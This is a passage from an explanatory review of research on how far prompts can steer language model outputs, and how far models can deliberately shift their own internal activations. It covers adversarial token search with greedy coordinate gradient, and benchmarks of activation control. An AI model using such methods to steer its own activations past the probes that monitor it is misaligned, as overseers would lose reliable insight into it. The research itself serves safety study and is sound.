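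The argument assumes a "well-trained" model, and the researchers believe that the models of 2023 largely met their conditions for this. It also assumes that the user has enough time and memory. This second assumption is strong because, in their description of a chatbot, the oldest tokens drop out once the text exceeds a maximum length. A user who is allowed to write that many tokens can replace the entire state, so the starting point no longer matters. The conclusions are deduced from these assumptions and are only as reliable as they are. The researchers tested the assumptions in limited experiments.

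If users can steer a chatbot to any output, so can attackers. But the designer can also influence the conversation by choosing how the system samples tokens. Soatto and colleagues compare this to a robot planning its path around an obstacle, because the sampling rule can turn the conversation away before it enters an undesirable region. The reachable set therefore depends on the sampling rule and filters as well as the model, so a designer can shrink it without changing the weights.

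### A limit on attention

Bhargava and colleagues looked for outputs that a user cannot reach. They split the input into fixed tokens, such as the text so far, and $k$ tokens that the user controls. Only attention carries information between tokens, so a limit on attention also limits the user's influence.

Take one fixed token. Its attention head gives every token $j$ a positive weight $w_j$ and outputs the weighted average of their value vectors $v_j$. Let $g$ be the total weight of the fixed tokens, $s$ the total weight of the user's tokens, and $\bar y$ the output that the fixed tokens would give alone. The output is then

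$$y = \frac{g}{g+s}\,\bar y + \frac{1}{g+s}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{user}} w_j v_j.$$

Suppose the user wants the output $y^*$. The part of $\bar y$ orthogonal to $y^*$, with length $b$, is in the way. In the output it has length $gb/(g+s)$, and the user's tokens have to cancel it. If their value vectors have length at most $C$, they contribute at most $sC/(g+s)$, so cancelling requires $sC \ge gb$. Each of the user's tokens has a weight of at most $e^\alpha$, which means that $s \le k e^\alpha$. The target is therefore unreachable whenever

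$$b > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}C}{g}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad C = \sigma_v M_u.$$

Here $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the lengths of the longest user vector and the longest fixed vector. The three $\sigma$ are the largest factors by which the head's query, key and value matrices stretch any vector, and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the dimension of the key vectors. For example, with $g=20$, $e^\alpha=5$, $C=2$ and $b=1.5$, the right side is $0.5k$. One or two tokens can't produce the target, but the theorem doesn't rule out three.

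The theorem can prove that a target is unreachable, but not that it is reachable. It also assumes the worst case throughout. Bhargava and colleagues note that the bound is loose when a matrix stretches a few directions much more than the rest. It can be very loose because $\alpha$ is in an exponent. $e^\alpha$ is about 7 for $\alpha=2$ but 485 million for $\alpha=20$, where the bound excludes almost nothing.

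The theorem also covers only a single attention layer. From the second layer on, the vectors of the fixed tokens contain information from any user tokens before them, so these vectors are no longer fixed. Bhargava and colleagues leave extending the theorem to a whole network as an open problem.

### Ten tokens in front of a text

They also searched for short strings that, when placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next token. The passages came from Wikipedia and were 8 to 32 tokens long. For strings of up to three tokens, they built the string backwards, trying the whole vocabulary at each step and keeping the best token. For strings of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that others had developed for breaking models' safeguards. It starts from random tokens. It then uses gradients to suggest replacements, tests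 768 candidate strings and keeps the best, repeating these steps 34 times.

| Target token | Falcon 7B | Llama 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that actually comes next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The search reached these shares of targets with at most ten added tokens, on models that are now more than three years old. Some of the successes in the first row were easy, because a good model often ranks the correct token first even without added tokens. The failure rate fell roughly exponentially as the number of added tokens increased.

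The last row shows that, among the targets the search reached, a token's original rank hardly predicted how long a string it needed. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A developer therefore can't assume an output is unreachable just because the model normally gives it a low probability.

We can conclude less from the failures, since the search may have missed a string that works. Bhargava and colleagues report that Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about $10^{48}$ strings of ten tokens, and the search tested around 26,000 of them for each target. All the figures in the table are therefore lower bounds on what prompts can do.

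### A conversation as a control system

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng and colleagues studied whole replies over several turns. The starting state $x_0$ is the opening of a conversation. The user sends a message $u_0$, the model replies with $x_1$, the user responds with $u_1$, and so on:

$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1},\dots,x_0;\,u_{t-1},\dots,u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

The function $\phi$ is the model, including its rule for choosing tokens, and $h$ measures the property of interest. For length, $h$ counts characters; for formality, it is a neural network that scores each text from 0 to 1. The method needs only the messages and the scores, so it works on any model, including one whose weights are secret.

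A formality score can take any value from 0 to 1, but a model can write only countably many texts, so some exact scores, such as 1/3, may never occur. To avoid calling a model uncontrollable for this trivial reason, Cheng and colleagues accept any score within a tolerance $\gamma$ of the target. With $\gamma = 0.1$, they divide the scale into $N=10$ bins of width 0.1.

The estimated reachable set also leaves out rare outputs. A bin counts as reachable from a starting state only if at least a share $p$ of dialogues end in it when the user's requests come from a fixed distribution, such as formality levels drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. This test is much narrower than asking whether any prompt could reach the bin. An attacker's string of odd tokens has practically no chance of appearing among the sampled requests, so an attacker may be able to reach outputs outside the estimated set.

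### How many dialogues are enough

To estimate the reachable set from one starting state, the experimenter runs $m$ dialogues and records where they end. A bin with probability $p$ or more escapes all $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance that at least one of $N$ such bins escapes is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this to a small value $\delta_R$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta_R/N)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

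The theorem also requires at least $N$ samples. The argument does not depend on how the model works. As a check, Cheng and colleagues treated 10,000 replies from Google's Gemma3-4B as the ground truth and repeated the procedure 200 times with smaller samples. For $\delta_R = 0.05$, the formula requires 104 dialogues, but about 40 would have been enough.

For the controllable set, the experimenter draws $k$ starting states, estimates a reachable set for each and keeps only the bins that appear in every one. Suppose a bin is reachable from less than a share $1-\alpha$ of starting states. It survives all $k$ draws with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average $a$ exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $a/\epsilon$. The amount of wrongly included bins therefore exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^k/\epsilon$. Setting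 this to $\delta_C$ gives

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 10 bins, $p=0.05$ and $\delta_R=0.001$, the first formula gives $9.210/0.0513 \approx 179.6$, so the experimenter needs 180 dialogues from each starting state. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=\delta_C=0.05$, the second gives $5.991/0.1054 \approx 56.9$, or 57 starting states. Together that makes 10,260 dialogues. The overall confidence is at least

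$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.999^{57} \approx 0.90.$$

$\delta_R$ has to be tiny because all 57 estimates must be right at once. With $\delta_R = 0.05$, the overall confidence would be about 5 per cent. For their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues used a computer to find the combination that gives 95 per cent confidence with the fewest dialogues. For formality, this was 61 starting states with 204 dialogues each, or 12,444 dialogues in total.

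Rare outputs are expensive, since $m$ grows roughly as $1/p$. In one example, the paper asks whether prompting can keep a toxicity score below 0.4, with 8 bins, $p=0.001$ and $\delta_R=0.05$, and gives 2,204 as the number of samples. The formula actually requires 5,073. (The printed figure seems to mix logarithms to base 10 with natural ones.)

The guarantee limits only how much the estimate wrongly includes. The estimate can still leave out a bin that belongs in the $\alpha$-controllable set, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues claim. For example, a bin that is reachable from 95 per cent of starting states belongs in the set for $\alpha=0.1$, but the probability that it stays in the estimate after 57 draws is only $0.95^{57}$, or 5 per cent. A bin may therefore be missing from the estimate because a single sampled starting state failed to reach it.

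The estimate can also include outputs that count as unreachable, which the proof does not account for. At $p=0.05$, an output that ends 4 per cent of the dialogues from some starting state counts as unreachable, but 180 dialogues will almost certainly produce it at least once, so the estimate will include it. The method is still useful, but both problems make its results less exact than the stated confidence suggests.

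### Asking for a level of formality

The main experiment used three small models: Gemma3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Another model wrote the conversation openings. The user then asked for a story with a given percentage of formality. If the story's formality score missed the target, the model received a scripted message with the requested and actual scores and whether the text was too formal or too informal. This continued for up to five turns. The models always chose the most probable next token.

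Without examples, no model covered the whole scale within five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. When the first message contained five short texts labelled 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent formal, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, and SmolLM3-3B covered 57 per cent of it. A single turn with five examples worked better than five turns of feedback without examples for Qwen and Gemma, but worse for SmolLM3.

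Full coverage is a modest result, because the estimated reachable set contains everything within 0.1 of an observed score. Five texts with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the scale. A model that copied the nearest of the five examples in its prompt would cover 80 per cent of it, if the scorer agreed with the labels. Qwen came close to doing this in three dialogues that Cheng and colleagues examined. When asked for 25.65 per cent, it adapted the 25 per cent example ("Wow I'm so tired") into a complaint about the weather that scored 12.27. After one round of feedback, it wrote another that scored 25.24.

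Coverage also doesn't measure how closely outputs match requests. A model that wrote at random levels of formality, regardless of the number requested, would cover the whole scale. Two image generators came close to this when asked for a particular colour saturation. They produced the full range, but the correlation between request and result was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the requested and actual scores. With examples, Qwen had the smallest median gap, 0.09.

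One might expect repeated feedback to bring the score steadily closer to the target. Instead, the models often overshot, moving from too informal to too formal or back, and this was more noticeable for Qwen and Gemma when they had examples. In another of the three dialogues, Qwen got stuck. Asked for 96.31 per cent, it scored between 99.6 and 99.8 on every turn, changed a word or two each time and returned in the fifth reply to the sentence it had written in the second. (All five replies were within the tolerance of 0.1, so this dialogue counts as a success.)

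Coverage kept rising with model size across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, when the prompt contained no examples. The accuracy of the scores improved mainly among the smaller models, and the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues compare this with an average error of 0.33 for random scores, but a model whose output always scored 0.5 would also miss by 0.25 on average. It is uncertain whether the trend continues in the much larger models that most people use today.

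Success on one task didn't predict success on another. For average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, coverage with examples was 61 per cent for Gemma, 18 per cent for SmolLM3 and 7 per cent for Qwen, which often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. The guarantee is of little help here, because a tolerance of 0.1 gives 80 bins. Even a model that always produced the requested length would end only 1 dialogue in 80 in each bin, below the threshold $p=0.05$. When asked for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3 was usually right, but it did not count as controllable because it failed from some openings.

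### Why one token is easy and a scale is hard

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they allow the user different inputs. Bhargava and colleagues searched for a new string for every target, with access to the model's gradients, and accepted gibberish. In *GenCtrl*, the user could change only a number in a fixed sentence and then send scripted feedback. A failure there means that these requests don't produce the score, but another prompt may well produce it. For instance, a user could paste in a text of the right formality and ask the model to repeat it.

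The criteria also differ. The 97 per cent is a share of passage-target pairs, while the intersection in *GenCtrl* requires a target to be reachable from every sampled opening. If each target were reachable from a random 97 per cent of openings, the probability of its being reachable from all 61 would be only $0.97^{61}$, or 16 per cent. A high success rate for pairs is therefore compatible with a nearly empty controllable set.

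The kind of output also matters. When the target is a single token, a prompt succeeds as soon as that token ranks first, by any margin. Formality depends on many word choices, each of which becomes part of the input for the next, and the target is a band in the middle of a scale. Pushing harder in one direction helps a token rank first, but it overshoots the band for formality. Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of several tokens to future work, so nobody has run their kind of search on the formality task.

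The high success rates for single tokens matter most for judging the risk from attackers, because an attacker needs only one prompt to work once and can spend hours searching for it. The failures in *GenCtrl* matter more to a company that wants its chatbot to respond predictably to ordinary requests, but poor control through ordinary requests does not protect the chatbot from an attacker.

### Where intrinsic dimension enters

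The number of bins grows quickly with the number of properties the user wants to control at once. Ten bins each for formality, sentence length and average word length make 1,000 combinations. Cheng and colleagues point out that the relevant dimension is the intrinsic one. For example, if formal texts always had longer sentences and longer words, the three scores would lie near a curve, and a few dozen bins would cover it.

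The number of bins $N$ has little direct effect on how many dialogues are needed, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Doubling $N$ at $p=0.05$ takes 14 more dialogues per starting state. But the probabilities of all bins add up to 1, so more bins means a lower average probability for each, and $p$ has to shrink for the estimate to detect them. With $p=1/N$ and $\delta_R=0.001$, one property with 10 bins needs 88 dialogues per starting state, two such properties need 1,146 and three need 13,809. A set with 20 independent dimensions and 10 bins along each would need about $5\times10^{21}$, so estimating reachable activations this way is impractical even if they lie near a surface of only 20 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues suggest coarser targets in such cases, such as two bins for safe and unsafe.

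This argument is about the dimension of the measured outputs. We can't learn anything about the dimension or curvature of the activations from the dialogues, because models with quite different activations can produce the same texts. Suppose we added coordinates to a model's activations that record irrelevant details of the prompt and that no later layer uses. The intrinsic dimension of the activations would rise, but every reply would stay the same.

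The geometry of activations might still partly explain the failures. Perhaps the request for 30 per cent formality moves the activation to the wrong place on a curve, or off it. But the models may also have learned to write formally in general, may be unable to interpret a percentage of formality, or may interpret it differently from the scoring network. Cheng and colleagues say their method can't trace a failure to its cause inside the model.

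To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record the activations during the dialogues and check whether they change with the requested level. They could also steer the activations directly from the same openings, which the *GenCtrl* definitions allow as a form of input. If steering produced the missing levels of formality, then the later layers can produce them, and the problem would be in how the model turns a request into an activation.

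## How far a model can control its own activations

The researchers who asked models for a given level of formality did not check whether the activations changed to match. Others have tested this directly by asking a model to shift its activations in some direction and measuring whether they shift. The approach comes from neuroscience, where an experiment on monkeys had already linked low-dimensional patterns of neural activity to what an animal can learn to control.

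### Monkeys and a cursor

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, trained two rhesus macaques to move a cursor with brain activity alone. Between 85 and 91 electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, each supplied one signal. A computer converted these signals into the cursor's velocity, and the monkey had to move the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets around it.

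At any moment the signals form a vector with about 90 coordinates. Because the neurons are connected, some signals rise and fall together, and the vectors stay close to a set of much lower dimension. Sadtler and colleagues call this set the intrinsic manifold. They fitted it afresh each day as a flat set with ten dimensions. The best-fitting number ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged 9.8, but ten was nearly as good on most days. (A flat fit counts linear directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the intrinsic dimension estimates for language models.)

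Let $u$ be the vector of signals. Leaving aside some smoothing over time, the computer calculated the velocity $v$ in two steps,

$$z = A\,u, \qquad v = B\,z,$$

where $z$ has ten coordinates, one for each dimension of the manifold, and $v$ has two. Once a monkey controlled the cursor well, the researchers changed either $B$ or $A$. With a new $B$, the monkey could keep producing its usual patterns of activity but had to learn which pattern now moved the cursor where. With a new $A$, good control required new patterns, in which signals rose and fell together in unusual combinations.

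For example, suppose there were only three signals, $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$, and natural activity always had the form $(a, a, b)$. If the cursor's speed was originally $u_1 + u_2$, a change to $u_3$ is easy to learn because the monkey can already vary $b$. A change to $u_1 - u_2$ is much harder because the speed is then zero for every natural pattern, and the monkey can move the cursor only by making $u_1$ and $u_2$ differ. The real mappings of this second kind were less extreme.

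One monkey had 600 trials with each new mapping and the other had 400. Sadtler and colleagues measured learning on a scale from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for a full return to the earlier success rate and speed. They analysed 42 sessions in which the new mapping stayed within the manifold and 54 in which it did not. Both monkeys learned significantly more in the within-manifold sessions ($p < 10^{-6}$ for one and $p < 10^{-3}$ for the other). When the original mapping returned after these sessions, the monkeys were briefly worse at it, a sign that they had adapted to the new one. Their performance did not drop this way after the outside-manifold sessions.

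The researchers left out sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new mapping. For one monkey, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions but only 2 of 30 within-manifold ones. If the monkey gave up because it couldn't control the cursor, the published difference between the two kinds of mapping is too small. The mappings were otherwise well matched. They initially worsened performance by similar amounts, lay at similar angles to the original mapping and required similar changes in individual signals.

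The manifold in this experiment may partly reflect the task, since reaching eight targets on a flat screen doesn't require much variety in neural activity. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, a modelling paper on the same result, raises this concern about neuroscience experiments in general. The result also applies only to learning over a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that monkeys could learn outside-manifold mappings over several days, perhaps because the manifold would change.

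### Labelled sentences in place of a cursor

The connections between an animal's neurons can change while it practises, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt. Anything the model learns from the prompt must therefore be held in its activations. In neurofeedback, a person sees a live measure of their own brain activity, such as a fear score, and tries to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to models with fixed weights.

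Ji-An and colleagues chose a layer and a direction $w$ in its activations. For each of many sentences, they averaged the activations over all tokens and took the inner product with $w$. They labeled the sentence 1 if the result was high and 0 if it was low. They then showed the model up to 256 labeled sentences in a prompt, without describing $w$, and asked it to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers supplied a sentence chosen at random, regardless of the label, and measured the activations as the model processed it.

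The sentences came from ETHICS, a collection of first-person accounts of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. One choice of $w$ was the direction of a probe trained to distinguish the two. The others were principal components of the activations. Most of these components overlapped little with the probe and had no obvious meaning.

To measure control, the group used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average results under the two instructions divided by their standard deviation:

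$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}.$$

If both sets of results are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen result under "imitate label 1" exceeds a randomly chosen one under "imitate label 0" 50 per cent of the time at $d=0$, 64 per cent at $d=0.5$, 76 per cent at $d=1$ and 92 per cent at $d=2$.

In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, control was strongest along the probe direction. It was weaker along early principal components, which account for most of the variance, and weakest along late ones such as the 512th. More examples gave stronger control. The implicit task produced a similar pattern with much smaller effects, close to zero in the early layers. Most of the control in the explicit task therefore came from the text the model generated, because moral sentences produce moral-looking activations when the model processes them as input.

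Across models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, control along the probe direction generally increased with depth and model size, and was stronger in Llama than in Qwen. In the explicit task, Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push the activations further along the probe direction than uncontrolled sentences did. In the 8B model, the effect increased up to the layer for which the group had trained the probe, stayed roughly constant after that and fell sharply at the last layer. The group interprets the fall as the last layer erasing the signal, but this layer may simply prepare the choice of the next token, for which most of the signal is irrelevant.

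Prompts aimed at one direction also moved the activations along others. Examples labelled by an early principal component usually shifted activations along that component less than examples labelled by something else did. A natural reading is that the examples suggest some general kind of sentence, which differs from other sentences in many directions at once. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model selects a direction and moves along it.

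### Evidence for a "metacognitive space"

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether a model could report its activations, by asking it to predict the label of a new sentence. Accuracy improved with more examples and was again highest for the probe direction and higher for early components than for late ones. It stayed well below that of an ideal observer with full access to the activations. (With the same set-up, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B could often predict well above chance how strongly a candidate answer was present in their own activations.)

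Ji-An and colleagues conclude from these results that the directions a model can report or control span a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the activations have coordinates. They base this on a short list of directions, along which performance declines from the probe and the first few principal components to the 512th. Because the decline is gradual, the size of the space depends on the performance cutoff used.

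Success along several directions also doesn't show that a model can control them independently. Suppose an instruction could only shift the activation by a multiple of $(3, 2, 1)$. Tests along each of the three axes would all succeed, but the reachable states would form a line, which has only one dimension. Researchers could estimate the dimension of the reachable space by measuring the average shift for each of many targets and counting how many independent directions those shifts span.

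A failed test is ambiguous too. The model might be unable to move its activations along the 512th principal component, or it might be able to but unable to infer from the examples which direction the labels describe. People would have the same difficulty with labels that correspond to nothing they can name.

Ji-An and colleagues see a parallel with the monkeys, who learned more easily within the intrinsic manifold, but the parallel is loose. The monkeys had hundreds of trials and saw the cursor move throughout, while the model had one attempt after reading a set of examples. The cause of the difficulty is also less clear in the model. Sadtler and colleagues matched their mappings carefully so that the manifold was the most likely explanation, whereas the model's early principal components differ from late ones in meaning as well as in variance.

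### What an outsider could infer

The explicit task doesn't require access to activations. If the sentences with label 1 describe helping people and those with label 0 describe harming them, any reader can guess what the labels mean and write another sentence to match. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) bases its objection on this. It borrows the term "privileged access" from philosophy, where it means a way of knowing one's own mental states that isn't available to anyone else. For example, a person knows that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from what the person does or says.

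Aoki and colleagues count a quantity in a language model as privileged if the model can reliably recover it, because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts can't. They illustrate the need for such a test with the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. One study had found that a model could state its own temperature correctly, but Siyuan Song and colleagues found in 2025 that these statements followed the style of the text. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. A different model that saw the prompt and the sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

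The implicit task seems to avoid this problem because the researchers supply the sentence. Aoki and colleagues object that the model may still prepare to write something moral or immoral, whichever the examples suggest, and that its activations on the supplied sentence may contain traces of this preparation. The direction would then shift because of what the model was about to write, which an outsider could have predicted from the prompt.

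The objection is a good reason not to use the word "metacognitive", but the shift in activations still occurs. In the implicit task, the activations depended on the instruction even though the supplied sentences had nothing to do with it. So the context can change how a model represents a sentence that it didn't choose. The objection concerns how the model identifies the direction, and it is strongest for the moral probe, whose meaning is easy to guess. For a principal component with no obvious meaning, one could test the objection by giving the same labelled examples to an unrelated model. If that model predicted the labels equally well, the original model's success would not be evidence of privileged access.

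### A fixed sentence and a score

Aoki and colleagues designed a task that an outsider could not solve. They prompt the model to maximise a score while replying with only one given sentence. After each reply, a probe reads the average activation over the sentence at one layer, and the model receives its score, a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt contains no explanation of how the score is computed. Each session lasts 50 turns and uses the same sentence throughout.

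The probes detected positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, and each property had its own data set of 245 or 256 sentences. For sentiment, the researchers chose neutral sentences, which leave room to move in both directions. In one condition, the score was $100p$, rounded down, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the positive, acceptable or true label. A second condition used 100 minus that number, and a third used random scores. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B, each at five depths. After each turn, they also asked the model, outside the main conversation, to classify the sentence itself, for example as positive or negative.

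A model that controlled its activations would raise $p$ when high values of $p$ earned high scores and lower $p$ when high values earned low scores. For sentiment in the middle layer, $p$ rose over the session in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Repeating a sentence 50 times in a conversation about scores evidently changes how the model represents the sentence, whatever the scores are.

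The team then compared the final turns of the two non-random conditions in 120 tests, one for each combination of three data sets, four models, five depths and two measures (the probe and the model's own classification). After correction for multiple testing, 45 tests showed a significant difference in the expected direction. These included 24 of the 40 tests on sentiment but only 8 of the 40 on truth, and 19 of the 30 on Qwen3-8B but only 6 of the 30 on the larger Qwen3-32B. All effects were small, with Cohen's $d$ (or the corresponding measure for proportions) below 0.5.

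Forty-five significant results are too many to attribute to chance, but they don't necessarily mean that any model found the direction by trial and error. If $p$ is 0.7, the model receives a score of 70 in one condition and 30 in the other. If a high score affects the model as praise would, the model may represent the sentence more positively in the first condition, which would raise $p$ there without any trial and error. This would fit the concentration of significant results in the sentiment data. Testing it would require scores that have the same average in both conditions but still depend on the activations in opposite ways.

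It is also uncertain whether 50 turns provide enough information. Suppose the model had a record of its activation at every turn, and each score gave the exact position along the hidden direction. If the activations varied in only 20 dimensions, 50 such measurements would normally be enough to determine the direction within them. If they varied at random in all 4,096 dimensions, the best estimate would typically have a cosine similarity of only

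$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{4096}} \approx 0.11$$

with the true direction. Low-dimensional variation would therefore make the task far easier in principle. But the models always chose the most probable token and repeated the same sentence, so their activations changed from turn to turn only because the conversation grew longer. A monkey can try out different patterns of activity, but these models had no obvious way to do so.

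Aoki and colleagues caution that failure doesn't rule out privileged control, although success would be evidence of it, and that other models or properties might give different results. They do think current models may be less able to control hidden information than the earlier results implied.

### Thinking about bread

In other experiments, researchers explicitly tell the model what to represent. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, he told them not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the activations on the sentence aligned with a vector for the word. Alignment was above baseline in both cases, but higher when the models were told to think about the word. Offering a reward for thinking about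 the word, instead of directly instructing the models to, had similar effects. The basic result held for all the models he tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned this task into a benchmark with 25 openly available models, 50 neutral sentences and ten concepts, such as bread and volcanoes. To find a concept's direction at a layer, they took the activation at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. With $\hat c$ for this direction, rescaled to length 1, the strength of the concept in an activation $r$ is

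$$r\cdot\hat c = \|r\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. They averaged this over the tokens of the copied sentence and discarded any attempt in which the model didn't copy the sentence almost exactly.

Most of their measures compare the average strength under an instruction, $\bar x_{\text{instr}}$, with the average without one, $\bar x_{\text{base}}$, and divide by the standard deviation across sentences without one:

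$$d' = \frac{\bar x_{\text{instr}} - \bar x_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{base}}}.$$

The benchmark measures how much an instruction to "think about" a concept raises its strength, how far "do not think about" lowers it below its usual level, and whether requests for intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 produce strengths in the right order. It also measures whether the concept concentrates in a requested part of the sentence or at a requested layer, and how much it rises on the type of word where it rises least.

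| Model | Order of intensity | Raise | Weakest word type | Part of sentence | Single layer | Lower | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 13.96 | 3.42 | 4.82 | 0.027 | 0.43 | 0.538 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.68 | 12.81 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.040 | 0.14 | 0.415 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 6.08 | 1.78 | 3.44 | 0.034 | 0.17 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 7.12 | 0.96 | 3.99 | 0.016 | 0.22 | 0.346 |
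| GLM 5.2 744B | 0.50 | 7.11 | 1.35 | 3.72 | 0.012 | −0.13 | 0.271 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 1.38 | 0.16 | 2.32 | −0.012 | 1.45 | 0.249 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.35 | 0.74 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.007 | 0.28 | 0.059 |

(The order of intensity is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order. The other measures are in units of the baseline spread.)

Neutral sentences hardly differ in how much they express bread, so the standard deviation in the denominator is small, and the values for raising a concept can be high even if the activations don't move very far. Sentiment varies much more between sentences, which is one reason Aoki and colleagues' effects look tiny by comparison. The values for raising a concept also come from whichever layer gives the highest result, so even a model with no control would score slightly above zero.

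To combine the six measures, Kowalski and colleagues first convert each one to a number $p_i$ that is 0.5 for no effect and 1 for full control. For a measure with value $s$ and reference value $D$, this is $p_i = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{2D}$. The overall score is

$$S = 2\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 p_6)^{1/6} - 1.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the six numbers are 1, 0.926, 0.916, 0.849, 0.503 and 0.572, in the order of the table's columns. Their product is 0.207, and the sixth root of that product is 0.769. The model's score is 0.538, the highest of the 25 models.

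Almost every model is close to zero on lowering a concept below its usual level and on targeting a single layer. A model that had no effect on these two measures and got full marks on the other four would score 0.587, so a score near 0.5 is close to the practical ceiling. For three of the measures, the reference value is just above the best result in the group, so the scores compare these 25 models with each other and would change if a better model joined.

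### How fine the control is

In most models, the strength of the concept rose steadily as the instructed intensity went from level 1 to level 4. The phrase "think intensely about" was less reliable. It strengthened the concept in some models but weakened it in Mistral Small 3.1. Numbers may work better because the four instructions differ only in the number.

Models controlled position less precisely. When asked, they could strengthen a concept towards the end of a sentence, but had a weaker effect at the beginning or in the middle. When told to start after the fourth word or stop halfway, they missed the boundary by large and inconsistent amounts. They also failed to restrict a concept to punctuation or to adjectives. Without this restriction, concepts appeared most strongly on punctuation and on words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens carry little information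 and so leave room for other content.

No model could confine a concept to one layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so to represent bread at layer 20 alone, a model would have to add the concept there and cancel it at layer 21. In most models, the concept was strongest in the last 15 per cent of the layers. Ji-An and colleagues also found that effects persisted after the layer they targeted.

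In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the team replaced copying with a demanding task, factorising polynomials, but kept the same instruction to think about a concept. Accuracy fell from 96 per cent on the easiest problems to 11 per cent on the hardest. Control seemed to weaken slightly on harder problems, but the confidence interval for this trend included zero. The instruction to think about a concept had no detectable effect on accuracy at any difficulty.

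Kowalski and colleagues also measured control in intermediate versions of two Olmo models, which the developers publish. The overall score rose from between about 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.38 at the end of the main phase and about 0.4 in the finished models. As far as the researchers know, none of this training was aimed at control of activations. Much of the increase probably comes from better instruction-following, because an early model may not process "think about" as an instruction. The figures have no confidence intervals.

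### A named concept and a hidden direction

An instruction to think about bread names the target. The model computes an activation for the word "bread" in the prompt, and attention can carry part of it forward to the sentence the model is copying. This requires no information about the model's own activations beyond the ordinary connection between a word and its representation. The target isn't privileged by Aoki and colleagues' definition, since anyone who reads the prompt knows what it is.

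The result depends on the rest of the instruction as well as on the word itself. "Do not think about bread" contains the same word, yet in most models it leaves the concept near the level it has without any instruction. When the prompt specifies an intensity, the number also matters. So when people monitor a model, the activations they measure depend on its instructions as well as on the text it is writing.

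In Aoki and colleagues' task, by contrast, no word in the prompt points to the rewarded direction. The model would have to compare its activations at earlier turns with the scores that followed, work out what the high-scoring ones had in common and reproduce it. Ji-An and colleagues' task falls in between, because its examples illustrate a direction without naming it. Models respond clearly to a named concept and somewhat less to a direction illustrated by examples, especially if that direction lacks a clear meaning. They show no reliable control when they have only a score to go by. The comparison is inexact because the experiments also differ in models, directions and units.

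Lindsey reserves the term "introspection" for accurate descriptions of an internal state that depend causally on that state and that the model does not infer from its own output, so responding to a named concept does not qualify either. He also requires the model to have represented the fact that it is in that state before saying so, though he could test this only indirectly. When he added a concept's vector to the activations and asked whether anything unusual was present, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings. Most other models did worse, though all the models could represent a concept on request.

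### Whether larger models have more control

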